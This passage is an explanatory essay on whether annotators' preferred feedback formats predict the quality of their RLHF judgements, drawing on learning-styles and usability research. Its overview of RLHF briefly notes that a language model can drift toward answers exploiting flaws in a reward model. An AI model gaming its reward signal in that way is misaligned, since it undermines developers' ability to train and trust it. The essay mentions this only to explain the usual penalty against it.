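# Do people's preferences about how to give feedback predict the quality of the feedback they give to AI systems?

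## What are feedback formats, and what would it mean for a preference to predict quality?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training AI systems on people's judgements of what the systems produce. Developers of language models use it because people can often recognise a good answer, even though nobody can write down a formula for one. People can give these judgements in several feedback formats, such as rating a summary three stars out of five or replacing one of its sentences with a better one.

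People often prefer some feedback formats to others. Letting them choose is easy and might improve their feedback, since someone who enjoys writing comments may well write good ones. But a person can enjoy a format and be bad at it. *Understanding the Relationship between Interactions and Outcomes in Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning* (2021), a survey of research on people teaching machines, found "little discussion" of how the formats compare or how a designer should pick one.

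### From a judgement to a trained model

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe the usual training sequence in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text, and then learns to imitate answers that people have written. Next, people choose between pairs of the model's answers, and developers use these choices to train a reward model, a separate model that scores answers. In the last stage, the language model generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point, because the language model can otherwise drift towards answers that exploit flaws in the reward model.

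Researchers usually link people's choices to a reward model's scores with a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If the model gives answer A the score a and answer B the score b, the predicted chance that a person picks A is 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)). Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible. A judge who picks the worse answer therefore raises its score, and the language model then learns from that score.

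### One faulty summary in each format

Suppose a tenant posts a long message online explaining that her flatmate moved out in March owing her two months' rent, and asking whether she may keep his deposit. A model produces this summary: "I owe my flatmate two months' rent. Can I keep the deposit?" The summary is short and fluent, but it reverses who owes whom.

A judge rating an AI's response might give it two out of five. That takes seconds, but the number does not include the judge's reason, and another judge with the same opinion might give it a three. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) note in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that feedback on a single item "lacks any grounding", so the judge has to keep her own scale consistent from one item to the next.

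In a pairwise comparison, the judge also sees a second summary, "My flatmate left in March owing me rent", which omits the question about the deposit. She picks it as the better of the two, without needing a scale. But one choice carries very little information. The summaries differ in length and in how they end, as well as in who owes the rent, so the reward model has to infer from many such choices that the reversed debt was the problem. A ranking compares several summaries at once, which yields more information but, as Kaufmann and colleagues point out, takes more mental effort.

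To edit the summary, the judge changes "I owe my flatmate" to "My flatmate owes me", which shows where the error is and corrects it. The edit also produces a comparison without extra work, since the edited summary is presumably better than the original. A comment explains the error in words: "The flatmate owes the rent, not the writer." Comments can express almost anything, but they have to be converted into a training signal. For a demonstration, the judge writes a summary from scratch. She may never look at the faulty one, so her summary shows the model what a good summary is but not what was wrong with the original. Liu and colleagues observe that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

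Some projects collect several feedback formats from the same person. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023), a model wrote three summaries of each Reddit post. For each post, the same paid annotator compared two of the summaries, commented on the most important shortcoming of the third, and then wrote an ideal summary.

The same person can give conflicting opinions in different formats. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) describes cases in which people's ratings of two responses contradicted their rankings of the same two, and traces the contradictions to systematic differences between the formats. When annotators ranked, their explanations focused on contrasts, such as one response sounding "a bit unnatural" beside the other. The tenant's summary could be judged differently in each format. A judge who rates it alone may not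 go back to the post to check who owes whom, but one who sees both summaries is very likely to notice that they contradict each other.

### Four things called a preference

Here, "preference" refers to which format people prefer for giving their judgements, whereas "preference data" in this field normally means data about which answers people prefer. A preference for a format can mean four different things.

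A person's preference for a feedback format can be defined in at least four ways, and each may point to a different format. A judge evaluating summaries may state a preference for writing comments, because they let her explain herself, but by her fortieth summary she may be using star ratings when free to choose. She may find comparisons easiest, in the sense that they require the lowest cognitive load. And she may feel most confident in her edits, because she can see that the summary is right once she has finished with it.

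In *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) list separate ways to evaluate feedback. They put users' satisfaction and choice of format under expressiveness, which is how well a format lets people convey what they intend. They put cognitive load under ease, and users' own uncertainty under another heading. They also warn that other factors can distort free choices. Whatever people think of a format, they will click on it if its button is large and near the top of the screen, or if it pays the same for less work.

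Confidence could plausibly predict feedback quality, and a small test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) offers indirect evidence. Ten people compared pairs of chatbot responses, then repeated the task three days later without seeing their earlier choices. When they had first called one response "much" better, they favored it again in 34 of 46 cases (74%). When they had called it "slightly" better, they did so in 17 of 29 (59%). That is the expected direction, but with only 75 comparisons the gap could easily be luck. The test also measured how strongly people preferred particular responses, so it doesn't show whether someone who trusts her edits more than her ratings edits better.

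### Four measures of quality

The most direct measure of feedback quality is accuracy on items with known answers. A researcher plants summaries whose faults she already knows and counts how often the judge catches them. Metz and colleagues recommend a reference set of this sort for estimating a judge's biases. This method can test whether a judge notices that a summary reverses who owes whom, but not whether she chooses the right tone for a letter of condolence, which has no known answer. Many projects settle for something closer to an attention check. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators had to recognise planted pairs of identical responses. Passing that test shows that a judge reads the responses, but it is weak evidence that she would notice an error like the reversed debt.

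Researchers can measure how consistently people judge repeated items without knowing the correct answers. The people in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* favored the same response both times in 68% of their comparisons overall. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined PRISM, a public data set of people's scores for chatbot replies. They found that one annotator had scored the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions, so the annotator probably had no opinion of it to measure.

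A judge can be perfectly consistent and still be useless, though, for example by giving every summary a three. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one annotator may read "helpful" as "informative" while another reads it as "emotionally supportive", and each may apply that reading consistently. Having each annotator rate the same items twice would not reveal the difference. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* reports results that fit this concern. Annotators rated pairs of responses on a five-point scale, and when they saw a pair again after a delay, in reverse order, no rating moved by more than one point. Yet the correlation between different annotators was 0.69 for form and only 0.45 for meaning, where 1 would be perfect. Formats with fewer options also make raters look more consistent. Someone who answers at random will repeat her choice between two summaries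 half the time, but will almost never repeat a score on a 100-point scale.

Agreement between judges is the easiest figure for projects to get, and it is often used as a stand-in for quality. But it depends heavily on the items. When nearly all of them deserve the same label, two people can agree almost every time without looking very hard. *FFE-Hallu* (2026), a benchmark of Persian idioms and proverbs, had two native speakers label the outputs of several language models as correct, incorrect or invented. They agreed on 94% of the outputs of Qwen3-235B, the weaker model, whose made-up idioms were easy to spot, and on 91.5% of those of GPT-4.1, whose errors were more plausible. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was lower for Qwen (0.58) than for GPT-4.1 (0.84). These figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 86% agreement on the Qwen outputs and 47% on the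 GPT-4.1 outputs.

Judges can also agree because they make the same mistake. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) hypothesizes that people more readily believe a confidently worded statement than a hesitant one. If so, two judges may both approve the tenant's summary because it sounds confident, and their agreement will look like reliability. Low agreement is just as hard to interpret, since two careful people may want different things from a summary.

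Developers ultimately care about how well the trained model performs. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) compared formats by this measure and found that models trained on pairs from targeted edits, each fixing one highlighted passage, did better than models trained on ordinary pairwise comparisons. This measure captures things the others miss, such as how much a model can learn from each judgement, but it reflects both the feedback and the method of learning from it. Scheurer and colleagues told GPT-3 models of different sizes to remove particular offensive words from a sentence. The largest model produced exactly the right sentence 38.5% of the time, the next largest 8.2% and the smallest 1.2%. The instructions were equally clear in every case, but someone who tested only the small models would have judged comments to be a poor format.

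Judging feedback by the performance of the model it trains has two further limits. Researchers usually rely on human comparisons to decide which trained model is better (four people made 263 of them in the study of targeted edits), so errors that people commonly make in comparisons can also affect this final evaluation. A trained model also normally learns from many people at once, so its performance can show that one format beat another on average, but not which people gave better feedback in the format they preferred. To learn that, researchers would need to train separate models on feedback from people who got their choice of format and people who did not.

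### Three claims and a worked example

"People give better feedback in the format they prefer" can mean several things, and the evidence for one of them is often no evidence for the others. A simple model of a person's quality in a given format helps to separate them:

quality = overall mean + person + format + person-by-format fit

The person term reflects that some judges are better than others in every format. The format term, or format effect, is the average difference a format makes across all people. *RLHF-Blender* (2023), which presents an interface for collecting several kinds of feedback, lists the type of feedback and the personality of the person giving it as separate influences on quality. The fit term is the remaining part, which depends on the particular person using the particular format. The matching claim is only about this term, and holds that fit is higher in the format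 a person prefers.

The format of feedback does affect people's judgements. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings, with each expert using both ratings and pairwise comparisons on the same paintings. They turned each expert's judgements into a ranking, which agreed with the group's consensus on 79% of pairs for comparisons and 69% for ratings. These figures strictly measure agreement, and the experts made far more comparisons than ratings, but comparisons kept their advantage when the researchers equalised the numbers. This is good evidence that comparisons order paintings more reliably. It is not evidence for or against matching, because an average over experts can't show whether those who liked ratings were relatively better at them.

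Now take an invented case with a somewhat smaller gap. Comparisons average 73% accuracy on items with known answers, and ratings average 67%. Half the people prefer each format. Suppose the matching claim is true, so that fit adds 2 points in the preferred format and subtracts 2 in the other. Leaving aside differences in general ability, the scores are these:

| | Using comparisons | Using ratings |
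|---|---|---|
| People who prefer comparisons | 75% | 65% |
| People who prefer ratings | 71% | 69% |
| Everyone | 73% | 67% |

Preference predicts fit here, because in either format, the people who prefer it score 4 points higher than the people who don't. A researcher would be right to report this as a matching effect. But if everyone uses the format they prefer, the average score is 72% (half score 75% and half score 69%), one point lower than the 73% average when everyone uses comparisons.

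The reason is that free choice changes nothing for people who prefer comparisons. It only moves people who prefer ratings from comparisons, where they score 71, to ratings, where they score 69. We can infer from their preference that they are better at ratings than other people are, but not that ratings are their best format.

If the fit rises to 4 points, the result reverses, and free choice gives 74% while comparisons for all still give 73%. People who prefer comparisons now score 77 with comparisons and 63 with ratings, and people who prefer ratings score 69 with comparisons and 71 with ratings. The threshold is a fit of 3 points, half the gap between the formats. At exactly 3, people who prefer ratings score 70 in either format. Above 3, each group does best in its preferred format. This is a crossover interaction, the pattern that critics of learning styles have asked to see in classrooms.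 The share of people who prefer ratings changes how much free choice gains or loses, but not the threshold. With a format gap as large as the one among Zhao and colleagues' experts, about 9 points, fit would have to exceed roughly 4.6 points for free choice to beat comparisons for all.

The kind of preference matters too, because a question that tracks people's real strengths imperfectly can lose the benefit of a real crossover. Suppose the true fit is 4 points, but a quarter of the people in each group name the wrong format when asked. Three quarters gain 4 points by following their stated preference and one quarter lose 4, so the average gain is 2. Letting people choose then gives 72% again and loses the comparison.

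The person term can exaggerate the difference between formats. Suppose there is no fit, but people who like comparisons are better judges, scoring 5 points above the mean in every format, while people who like ratings score 5 points below it. If everyone uses their favorite, the comparison group scores 78 and the rating group 62. Only 6 points of that 16-point gap come from the format, and the other 10 come from the people. To separate the terms, a researcher has to test the same people in both formats or assign the formats at random.

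The last effect is the choice effect, which is any change in feedback quality caused by being allowed to choose a format, when the format used stays the same. Suppose two judges both prefer comparisons and both use them, one because she picked them and the other because the software offered nothing else. The format and its match to the judge's preference are the same in both cases. If the judge who picked does better, perhaps because she takes more care over work she feels is hers, choice itself has helped. In the 2-point example, a choice effect of more than 1 point would put free choice ahead of comparisons for all, without any crossover. Choice could also lower quality, if deciding on a format takes time and attention the judge would otherwise have spent on the summaries.

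## Do people learn better in the style they prefer?

Education researchers have spent decades studying a claim much like the matching claim. According to the learning-styles matching hypothesis, students learn more when they are taught in the form they prefer, such as diagrams for a "visual learner" and a lecture for an "auditory learner". *Providing Instruction Based on Students’ Learning Style Preferences Does Not Improve Learning* (Rogowsky, Calhoun and Tallal, 2020) cites a survey in which 93% of British teachers and 96% of Dutch teachers agreed that people learn better in their preferred style.

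### What would count as evidence

Pashler, McDaniel and colleagues (2008), in *Learning Styles*, accept that students have preferences and answer preference questionnaires fairly consistently from one day to another. They argue that only one kind of experiment can show whether schools should act on those answers. Researchers divide learners into groups by style, randomly assign the learners within each group to one of at least two teaching methods, and give everyone the same test at the end. To justify teaching to students' styles, the results must show a crossover interaction, meaning that the best method for one group is not the best for another.

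Students are assigned at random because, if they chose for themselves, the most motivated might all pick diagrams and make diagrams seem more effective than they are. If one group then took a picture quiz and the other a vocabulary quiz, differences in their scores could come from the quizzes as much as the teaching, so both groups take the same test.

The invented scores below show which results would pass.

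| Pattern | Visual learners, diagrams | Visual learners, lecture | Auditory learners, diagrams | Auditory learners, lecture | Crossover? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each group does best in its own style | 80 | 60 | 60 | 80 | Yes |
| The same, but visual learners are stronger throughout | 90 | 80 | 50 | 60 | Yes |
| Each group does best in the other group's style | 60 | 80 | 80 | 60 | Yes, but against matching |
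| Diagrams help visual learners and make no difference to auditory learners | 80 | 60 | 60 | 60 | No |
| Diagrams are best for everyone, but each group leads in its own style | 80 | 50 | 70 | 60 | No |

The bottom row, where preference predicts who will do better in a lecture but the school would get the highest scores by giving everyone diagrams, is the easiest to misread. The invented 73/67 example of comparisons and ratings had the same pattern. Pashler and colleagues point out that a graph of the same data can show lines that cross or lines that don't, depending on whether the horizontal axis shows the learners' style or the teaching method. A researcher can therefore draw what looks like a crossover even when one method is best for everybody.

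Pashler and colleagues concede that sorting the students might be worthwhile if, as in the row above it, diagrams help one group and do nothing for the other. Diagrams might be expensive to make, for instance. But Pashler and colleagues found no real results of that kind in research on learning styles.

In a literature of several thousand articles, Pashler and colleagues found only one classroom study that arguably met the standard. Sternberg and colleagues (1999) sorted gifted high school students by whether their strongest ability was analytical, creative or practical, and randomly assigned them to psychology classes with different emphases. Students whose class matched their strength did better on two of three kinds of assessment. Pashler and colleagues doubted the result because the comparison used only 112 of the 324 students, and the researchers had dropped outliers without explaining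 why and had not published the raw average scores. The study also sorted students by measured ability, so even a sound result would have shown little about preference.

### What single experiments found

Pashler and colleagues thought more highly of three experiments by Massa and Mayer (2006), whose computer lesson on electronics had help screens with either text or diagrams. Massa and Mayer sorted people using nearly 20 measures of preference and ability, and help that matched the learner did not work better on any of them. Brown (2023), in *The persistence of matching teaching and learning styles*, adds that people classified as visual learners and those classified as verbal learners all learned more from the picture-based help.

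The students who said they preferred pictures tended to pick the pictorial help when they had a choice. But the students' stated preferences had hardly any relation to their measured verbal and visual abilities. Outside the laboratory, students can even fail to choose what they say they prefer. Scientific American's *The Problem with "Learning Styles"* describes research in which nearly 70% of students did not use the study techniques that matched their stated preferences.

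Rogowsky and colleagues followed the Pashler design closely, with children aged 10 and 11 at a school in rural Pennsylvania. Each child listened to 13 short passages on one day and read 13 comparable passages on another, with the order varied between children, and answered written questions after each one. The children filled in a commercial learning-styles questionnaire only on the third day, so the results could not affect how they approached the passages.

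Of the 107 children with complete data, 73 had no clear preference for seeing or hearing. That left 22 visual learners and 12 auditory learners. The midpoints of the reported confidence intervals give these average scores:

| | After listening | After reading |
|---|---|---|
| Visual learners | 39.7 | 38.5 |
| Auditory learners | 29.5 | 27.8 |

Both groups scored slightly higher after listening, and the visual learners led by about ten points in both formats, so there was no crossover. The table mostly shows a large difference between the two groups, which a researcher who tested only reading could easily mistake for a matching effect.

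Twelve auditory learners are too few to rule out a small benefit from matching. A second analysis of all 107 children tested whether those who preferred seeing to hearing were also better at reading than at listening. The correlation was 0.05, which is compatible with a true correlation between about −0.14 and 0.24. A weak link is therefore possible, but a strong one is very unlikely.

Contrary to the matching hypothesis, children who more strongly preferred listening were slightly worse at it (r = −0.22). Rogowsky and colleagues suggest that by this age, a preference for listening may reflect difficulty learning to read. The questionnaire's report advises auditory learners to tell their teachers that they need to hear difficult material before reading it. If that explanation is right, the advice steers weak readers away from the reading practice they need.

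Rogowsky and colleagues' earlier experiment with adults also found no benefit from matching, either immediately after the lesson or two weeks later.

### Why matching feels as if it works

Many people report that being taught in their preferred style helps them, even though it seems to make little difference. *Learning style, judgements of learning, and learning of verbal and visual information* (Knoll, Otani and colleagues, 2017) tested one explanation, that people feel they are learning more in their preferred style.

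The researchers first measured how much each of the 52 students liked learning from words and from pictures. All the students were women (Jarrett, 2016, *It feels as though we learn better via our preferred learning style*). The students then studied 30 pairs of words and 30 pairs of pictures. While studying, they predicted how likely they were to remember particular pairs, sometimes straight after seeing a pair and sometimes after at least ten more items (Sumeracki, *How do Learning Styles Affect Learning Predictions?*). After two minutes on an unrelated task, they saw one item from each pair and had to recall the other.

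Students who preferred words more strongly were more confident just after studying a pair of words, and those who preferred pictures more strongly were more confident just after studying a pair of pictures. But their preferences were unrelated to how many pairs of either kind they recalled. Students recalled pictures better than words whatever their style, which Jarrett notes is a well-known pattern called the "picture superiority effect".

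The false confidence appeared only in students' immediate predictions, and after a delay their predictions no longer followed their preferences. Jarrett's explanation is that a student who has to predict later will try to recall the pair and notice if she can't. Right after seeing it, she can rely only on a feeling of ease or her belief about what kind of learner she is.

This was a small study, and remembering that "apple" went with "chair" is much simpler than understanding a lesson. But it gives a reason to doubt one common argument for trusting preferences, that people know from experience what works for them. Experience teaches people this only if they find out how well they did. A student eventually gets her exam results, but someone who rates chatbot responses may never learn which of her ratings were wrong. She could stay confident in a favorite format for years, whether or not it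 makes her ratings more accurate.

### A positive average with few crossovers

Experiments with a few dozen people can easily miss a modest effect, so *Is it really a neuromyth?* (Clinton-Lisell and Litzinger, 2024) pooled 21 studies, with 1,712 participants and 101 results. Each study had at least two groups with different learning styles, gave everyone the same test, and used teaching methods that matched one group's style but not another's.

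The average benefit of matching, measured as Hedges' g, was 0.31, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.57. (The paper's results section gives 0.32.) Hedges' g is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.31 means that the average student with matched teaching scores higher than about 62% of students with mismatched teaching. This benefit is modest, but it would be useful if real.

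Yet only 11 of the 42 outcome measures (26%) showed a crossover, in which each group did better with its own style.

Both results can be true at once. As in the example of comparisons and ratings, a crossover appears only if the benefit of matching is larger than the difference between the formats. The average gain from matching doesn't depend on that difference if the two groups of learners are the same size. Suppose that matching adds M points to every learner's score, and that the average learner scores G points higher with audio than with text. Auditory learners who switch from text to audio gain M + G, and visual learners who switch from audio to text gain M − G, so the average gain is M.

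One of the pooled studies, by Rassaei (2018), comes very close to this. In it, 62 students of English read passages in which definitions of new words appeared as text or audio. Auditory learners did much better with audio, their match, by 1.88 to 2.58 on four measures. Visual learners did much worse with text, their match, by 1.23 to 1.48. The simple average of these eight results is about +0.39, so the study adds to the evidence for matching, even though its practical lesson is to give everyone the audio.

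The count of crossovers is also weaker evidence than it looks, for either side. Clinton-Lisell and Litzinger counted a crossover whenever both groups had a g above zero, however small. If matching and format made no difference, each group's g would be above zero about half the time by chance, and both would be about a quarter of the time. A real difference between formats would lower that share, because it would raise one group's g and lower the other's. So the 26% doesn't mean that matching works in a quarter of cases.

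Four of the 11 crossovers come from Hazra and colleagues (2013), a study with only 15 verbal learners. On one of its tests, matching gave those learners an advantage of 0.04, with a standard error of about 0.5. In six of the 11 crossovers, at least one group's advantage is less than twice its standard error. The other five come from four studies. Two of these had 18 and 13 participants, and a third is a vocabulary experiment by Kassaian (2007), which Rogowsky and colleagues cite among the studies that cast doubt on learning styles.

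### How good the studies were

Clinton-Lisell and Litzinger graded the 21 studies against the standards of the What Works Clearinghouse, a US body that reviews education research, and five met them. The most common reason for failing was that researchers had not reported how reliable their tests were, which makes the results hard to trust even if the tests were sound. Most of the studies with crossovers did not meet the standards. Study quality did not significantly predict the size of the benefit, but comparing five studies with 16 could miss a considerable difference.

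In 85% of the studies, researchers also left out some participants because their style was unclear, which made the remaining group unusually favorable for matching. Lehmann and Seufert (2020), for example, kept only the 42 of 223 students who scored in the top third for one style and the bottom third for the other. Schools also have to teach the majority of students, who have no clear style, and there is no reason to expect matching to help them.

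The average doesn't include Massa and Mayer's experiments, which are among 12 further studies that had suitable designs but did not report enough statistics to pool. About a quarter of those 12 also showed a crossover.

The pooled results also vary widely. Most true effects would lie between about −1.4 and +2.0, based on the paper's estimate of how much they vary. None of the features that Clinton-Lisell and Litzinger examined explained the variation, including whether the same people tried both methods and whether the test used the same modality as the lesson. A teacher can therefore infer very little from the average of 0.31 about what would happen in her own classroom.

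Expectation may account for some of the benefit. In most of the studies, participants answered questions about their style shortly before the lesson, which could have shaped what they expected. Clinton-Lisell and Litzinger describe an experiment in which Moser and Zumbach (2015) gave students a learning-styles test and then told them false results. Students did better when the material matched their false style, but matching their actual style had no benefit. A label therefore seems able to improve performance even when it is wrong, perhaps because students try harder when they believe the material suits them.

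Clinton-Lisell and Litzinger conclude that the benefits of matching instruction to learning styles are "too small and too infrequent to warrant widespread adoption", which seems right as advice to schools. Their evidence is less conclusive about whether people's preferences help predict which style suits them at all. The results could reflect a small real benefit, or a mixture of expectation, selected participants and weak studies.

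### Why other reviews disagree

John Hattie and Timothy O'Leary of the University of Melbourne combined 17 earlier meta-analyses in 2025, with about 105,000 participants according to The ABP's *From Categories to Clarity*. According to their abstract, which appears in Education Research Report's *Learning Styles, Preferences, or Strategies?* (2025), studies that tested matching had an average effect of d = 0.04 (d is on nearly the same scale as g). Studies that correlated students' styles with their achievement had an average correlation of r = 0.24.

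An effect of 0.04 is close to zero, since the average matched student would do better than about 52% of mismatched students. The figure is also just below Clinton-Lisell and Litzinger's confidence interval, so the two reviews disagree somewhat. They drew on different research, and Clinton-Lisell and Litzinger included only studies in which every method matched one group of students and mismatched another. *The Modality-Specific Learning Style Hypothesis* (Aslaksen and Lorås, 2018), an earlier and smaller review, supports the lower figure. It found no overall improvement from matching across studies with comparable designs.

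The correlation of 0.24 is equivalent to a difference of about 0.5 on the same scale as the 0.04, so it is much larger than it may seem. But it shows only that students with certain "styles" get better results. It isn't evidence that matching teaching to students' styles helps, because a purely correlational study need not include anyone who received mismatched teaching.

Hattie and O'Leary explain these results by arguing that many of the studies confuse styles with learning strategies. For example, one popular questionnaire asks people whether they like to analyze things when they learn. A student who says yes is describing a way of studying, which probably helps her in most courses, however the teacher presents the material. It therefore belongs to the person term, not the fit term, in the model of feedback quality used earlier. Downes (2025), an education writer who liked the paper, summarises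 the problem as confusing teaching strategies with learning strategies.

This confusion can make the evidence for learning styles look much stronger than it is. *The Learning Styles Myth is Thriving in Higher Education* (Newton, 2015) examined 109 recent papers on learning styles. Of these, 97 (89%) reached a positive conclusion, but only one had tested whether matching teaching to people's learning styles helps them learn.

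### The best case for matching

Defenders of matching can fairly point out that its effect of 0.31 is above zero. Clinton-Lisell and Litzinger compare it with the effects of techniques that educators recommend. Dividing a lesson into segments that students work through at their own pace has an effect of 0.32, and removing interesting but irrelevant material has an effect of 0.33. However, both techniques require only one version of the lesson, while matching requires at least two versions and a way of sorting the students.

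Defenders of learning styles can also argue that studies put many people in the wrong group, which would make a true crossover shrink or vanish in the results. Brown describes an experiment by Krätzig and Arbuthnott (2006) in which students classified themselves as visual, verbal or kinesthetic learners (the last supposedly learn best by touch and movement). Their answers matched a questionnaire's classification in only 44.6% of cases, compared with 33% for random guessing among three equally common styles. Pashler and colleagues themselves say that many versions of learning styles "have simply not been tested at all". Errors in sorting are a good reason not to reject the hypothesis, but they do little to justify teaching to students' styles, because teachers have to use the same questionnaires.

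Experience can also seem to show that people learn better in the style they prefer. Downes describes helping a man who could not follow an explanation and said he preferred to work hands-on. Downes had him share his screen and gave him pointers as he did the task himself, and it was as if he "could suddenly see". Many teachers have a story like this, but it doesn't show how someone who preferred explanations would have done. Doing a computer task with help may be the best way for almost anyone to learn it.

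In my view, the most interesting evidence for defenders comes from related research that sorts students by ability. Pashler and colleagues review this research and accept that crossovers sometimes occur there. Cramer, Post and Behr (1989) taught fractions to nine- and ten-year-olds in either tightly structured, teacher-led lessons or looser, self-paced ones. On the harder problems, children who had scored low on a test of restructuring visual figures did better with the structured lessons, and high scorers did better with the looser ones. Callender and McDaniel (2007) placed questions inside a textbook chapter. The questions helped readers who had trouble forming a coherent picture of a text, but only on the points the questions covered. Better readers gained nothing from the questions and learned other parts of the chapter better without them.

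Such results are inconsistent. Several similar experiments found no interaction, and one found that lower-ability students did worse with the more structured method on a multiple-choice test. Still, the experiments that did find a crossover show that the best method can differ between people, and that studies can meet this standard of evidence. They don't show that people can identify their best method by saying which one they like.

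### From learners to judges

This research concerns how people take in information, and its null results are mostly about whether people remember or understand more when they read words or hear them. Someone who gives feedback to an AI system has usually understood the material already, or should have, and the format affects how she expresses her judgement. The null results therefore don't imply that a person who prefers to edit a summary will be no better at editing than at rating.

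Preferences could plausibly be more informative for feedback than for learning. People who edit for a living have had thousands of hours of practice, and they may prefer editing because they are good at it. Clinton-Lisell and Litzinger raise a similar possibility about students, that those who prefer reading may read more, get better at it, and so come to prefer it more strongly. In that case a preference would be a rough measure of ability, and the experiments that sort people by ability would be the better comparison. But we shouldn't assume this, because Massa and Mayer found almost no relation between preference and ability, and among the children in Pennsylvania, those who liked listening more tended to be worse at it. A judge might likewise prefer star ratings because she finds it hard to explain what is wrong with an answer, and be no better than anyone else at rating.

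The method of testing learning styles transfers to AI feedback much more securely than the null result does. Researchers can record which format people prefer for judging summaries, assign formats at random, and look for a crossover, just as they can for memorising word pairs. They would also be wise not to tell people that a format suits them, given what happened when students received false learning styles.

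A common test takes more thought to design for feedback than for lessons. Students who heard a lesson and students who read it can sit the same exam, because the exam is separate from the lesson. With feedback, researchers have to mark the rating or edit itself, and they can't directly compare a score of two out of five with a rewritten sentence. They have to put both on one scale before looking for a crossover, for instance by checking whether each judge caught the same planted error.

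## Do people work and judge better with the interface or scale they prefer?

Usability researchers, who study how well people can use software and other products, can more easily find a common test. They can give someone the same task in two versions of a program, time her and count her mistakes in each, and ask which she liked better. They have done this for decades, so there is plenty of evidence on whether people work best with the version they like best.

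### Preference and performance in usability studies

Nielsen and Levy's *Measuring usability* (1994) compared users' preferences with their performance across 57 published studies, according to Hornbæk and Law's *Meta-Analysis of Correlations Among Usability Measures* (2007). In about three quarters of the cases, users performed best with the design they preferred.

Nielsen and Levy worked only from published summaries, so they could record only whether a study's participants, as a group, preferred the design they performed better with. Suppose 20 people try a program with menus and with typed commands. Fifteen prefer menus, and the group is faster with menus on average. The study would count as agreement even if the five who preferred commands were also faster with menus, and so would lose time by following their preference. Those five matter most to the matching claim, because a designer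 who had to pick one version for everybody would pick menus, so matching would change the interface only for them.

The 75% therefore describes the format effect, meaning that the more popular design is usually the better one. It is less impressive than it sounds, because preference and performance would agree about half the time by chance when a study compares two designs.

Hornbæk and Law requested the raw data from 386 studies published from 2003 to 2005 and obtained 73 usable data sets. They used an international usability standard to sort the measures into effectiveness (getting the task right), efficiency (mostly speed) and satisfaction (which includes preference). Satisfaction had an average correlation of 0.16 with effectiveness and 0.20 with efficiency. Squaring these correlations shows that satisfaction accounted for about 3% of the variation in effectiveness and 4% in efficiency.

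Preference alone was a somewhat better predictor, with correlations of 0.24 with errors and 0.31 with time. In these studies, people's error rate was about 13% with the interfaces they preferred and 18% with the others, and they were about 20% faster with a preferred interface.

The format effect alone could produce these numbers, although they seem to support the matching claim. Suppose one interface has an error rate of 10.5% for everyone and another has 20.5%, and three quarters of people prefer the better one. The average error rate is then 13% when people use the interface they prefer and 18% when they use the other. In this example, preferring an interface doesn't improve anyone's performance with it, and the quarter who prefer the worse one make nearly twice as many errors with it as they would with the other.

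Frøkjær, Hertzum and Hornbæk argued in 2000 that researchers should not expect effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction to be correlated. In their experiment, 87 people solved 20 information-retrieval tasks about programming, and the time they took had almost no relation to the quality of their solutions. They suggested that the correlations weaken as tasks become more complex. Hornbæk and Law did not find this pattern in the 73 data sets, where the correlations were about the same for simple tasks, such as clicking on targets, as for complex ones, such as planning routes.

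The correlation between errors and efficiency depended more on the kind of error. It was 0.44 for errors people made while completing a task, such as missing a button, but only 0.16 for errors in the finished work. In the few studies that graded the quality of the work or had an expert assess it, quality was not significantly related to speed.

A judge can finish a task without noticing that her feedback was wrong, so the error gives her no reason to like the format less. For example, she might approve a summary that wrongly says a tenant owes the rent, then go straight on to the next summary. By contrast, someone who misses a button has to click again, which takes time and probably annoys her.

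### Two maps of the Paris Metro

Researchers have to look at individuals to test the matching claim. *Preference versus performance* (Roberts, Gray and Lesnik, 2016) did this with maps of the Paris Metro. The official map, like most metro maps, is "octolinear", meaning it has only horizontal, vertical and 45-degree lines. In Paris, this makes many routes zigzag. Roberts drew a second map with smooth curves instead.

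Eighty people from in and around Essex, England, most of whom did not know the Paris network, planned four journeys with each map. The journeys were hard, between distant stations and with two changes of train. About half the people started with the curved map and the rest with the official one. An experimenter used a stopwatch to time how long they took to plan each journey. Afterwards, with both maps in front of them, people filled in a questionnaire about each map and said which they would rather use.

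The 80 people took about 50 seconds to plan a journey with the official map and 40 seconds with the curved one. The estimated travel times were almost identical, so the quicker plans were no worse. Although 63 people were faster with the curved map, only 34 preferred it, while 38 preferred the official map and 8 had no preference.

The people who preferred the curved map were not the ones it helped most. The published statistics imply that the two groups' gains from it differed by only 1.3 seconds, with a margin of error of about 7 seconds. In a crossover, each group would have been faster with the map it preferred, so those who preferred the curved map would have had to gain more than 20 seconds from it to keep the overall average gain at 10 seconds. The experiment is therefore good evidence against a crossover in planning time, although it could have missed a small benefit from giving people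 the map they prefer.

People's choice of map agreed well with their answers to the questionnaire, which included statements about how usable each map was (a correlation of 0.72), so they weren't choosing at random. Their opinions about usability were consistent but unrelated to how fast they had been.

Roberts and colleagues then had 72 people plan six journeys with each of three Berlin maps: one octolinear, one curved, and one "multilinear", with straight lines at any angle. Average planning times hardly differed between the maps, so even a small benefit from using a preferred map would have made each group fastest with the map it chose. But people were not measurably faster with their chosen map than with the other two.

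Planning time is only one kind of performance, and hardly anyone in these experiments made an outright error. The results therefore can't show whether people make fewer mistakes with a map they like, which limits what we can conclude from them about feedback.

### Why preference and performance come apart

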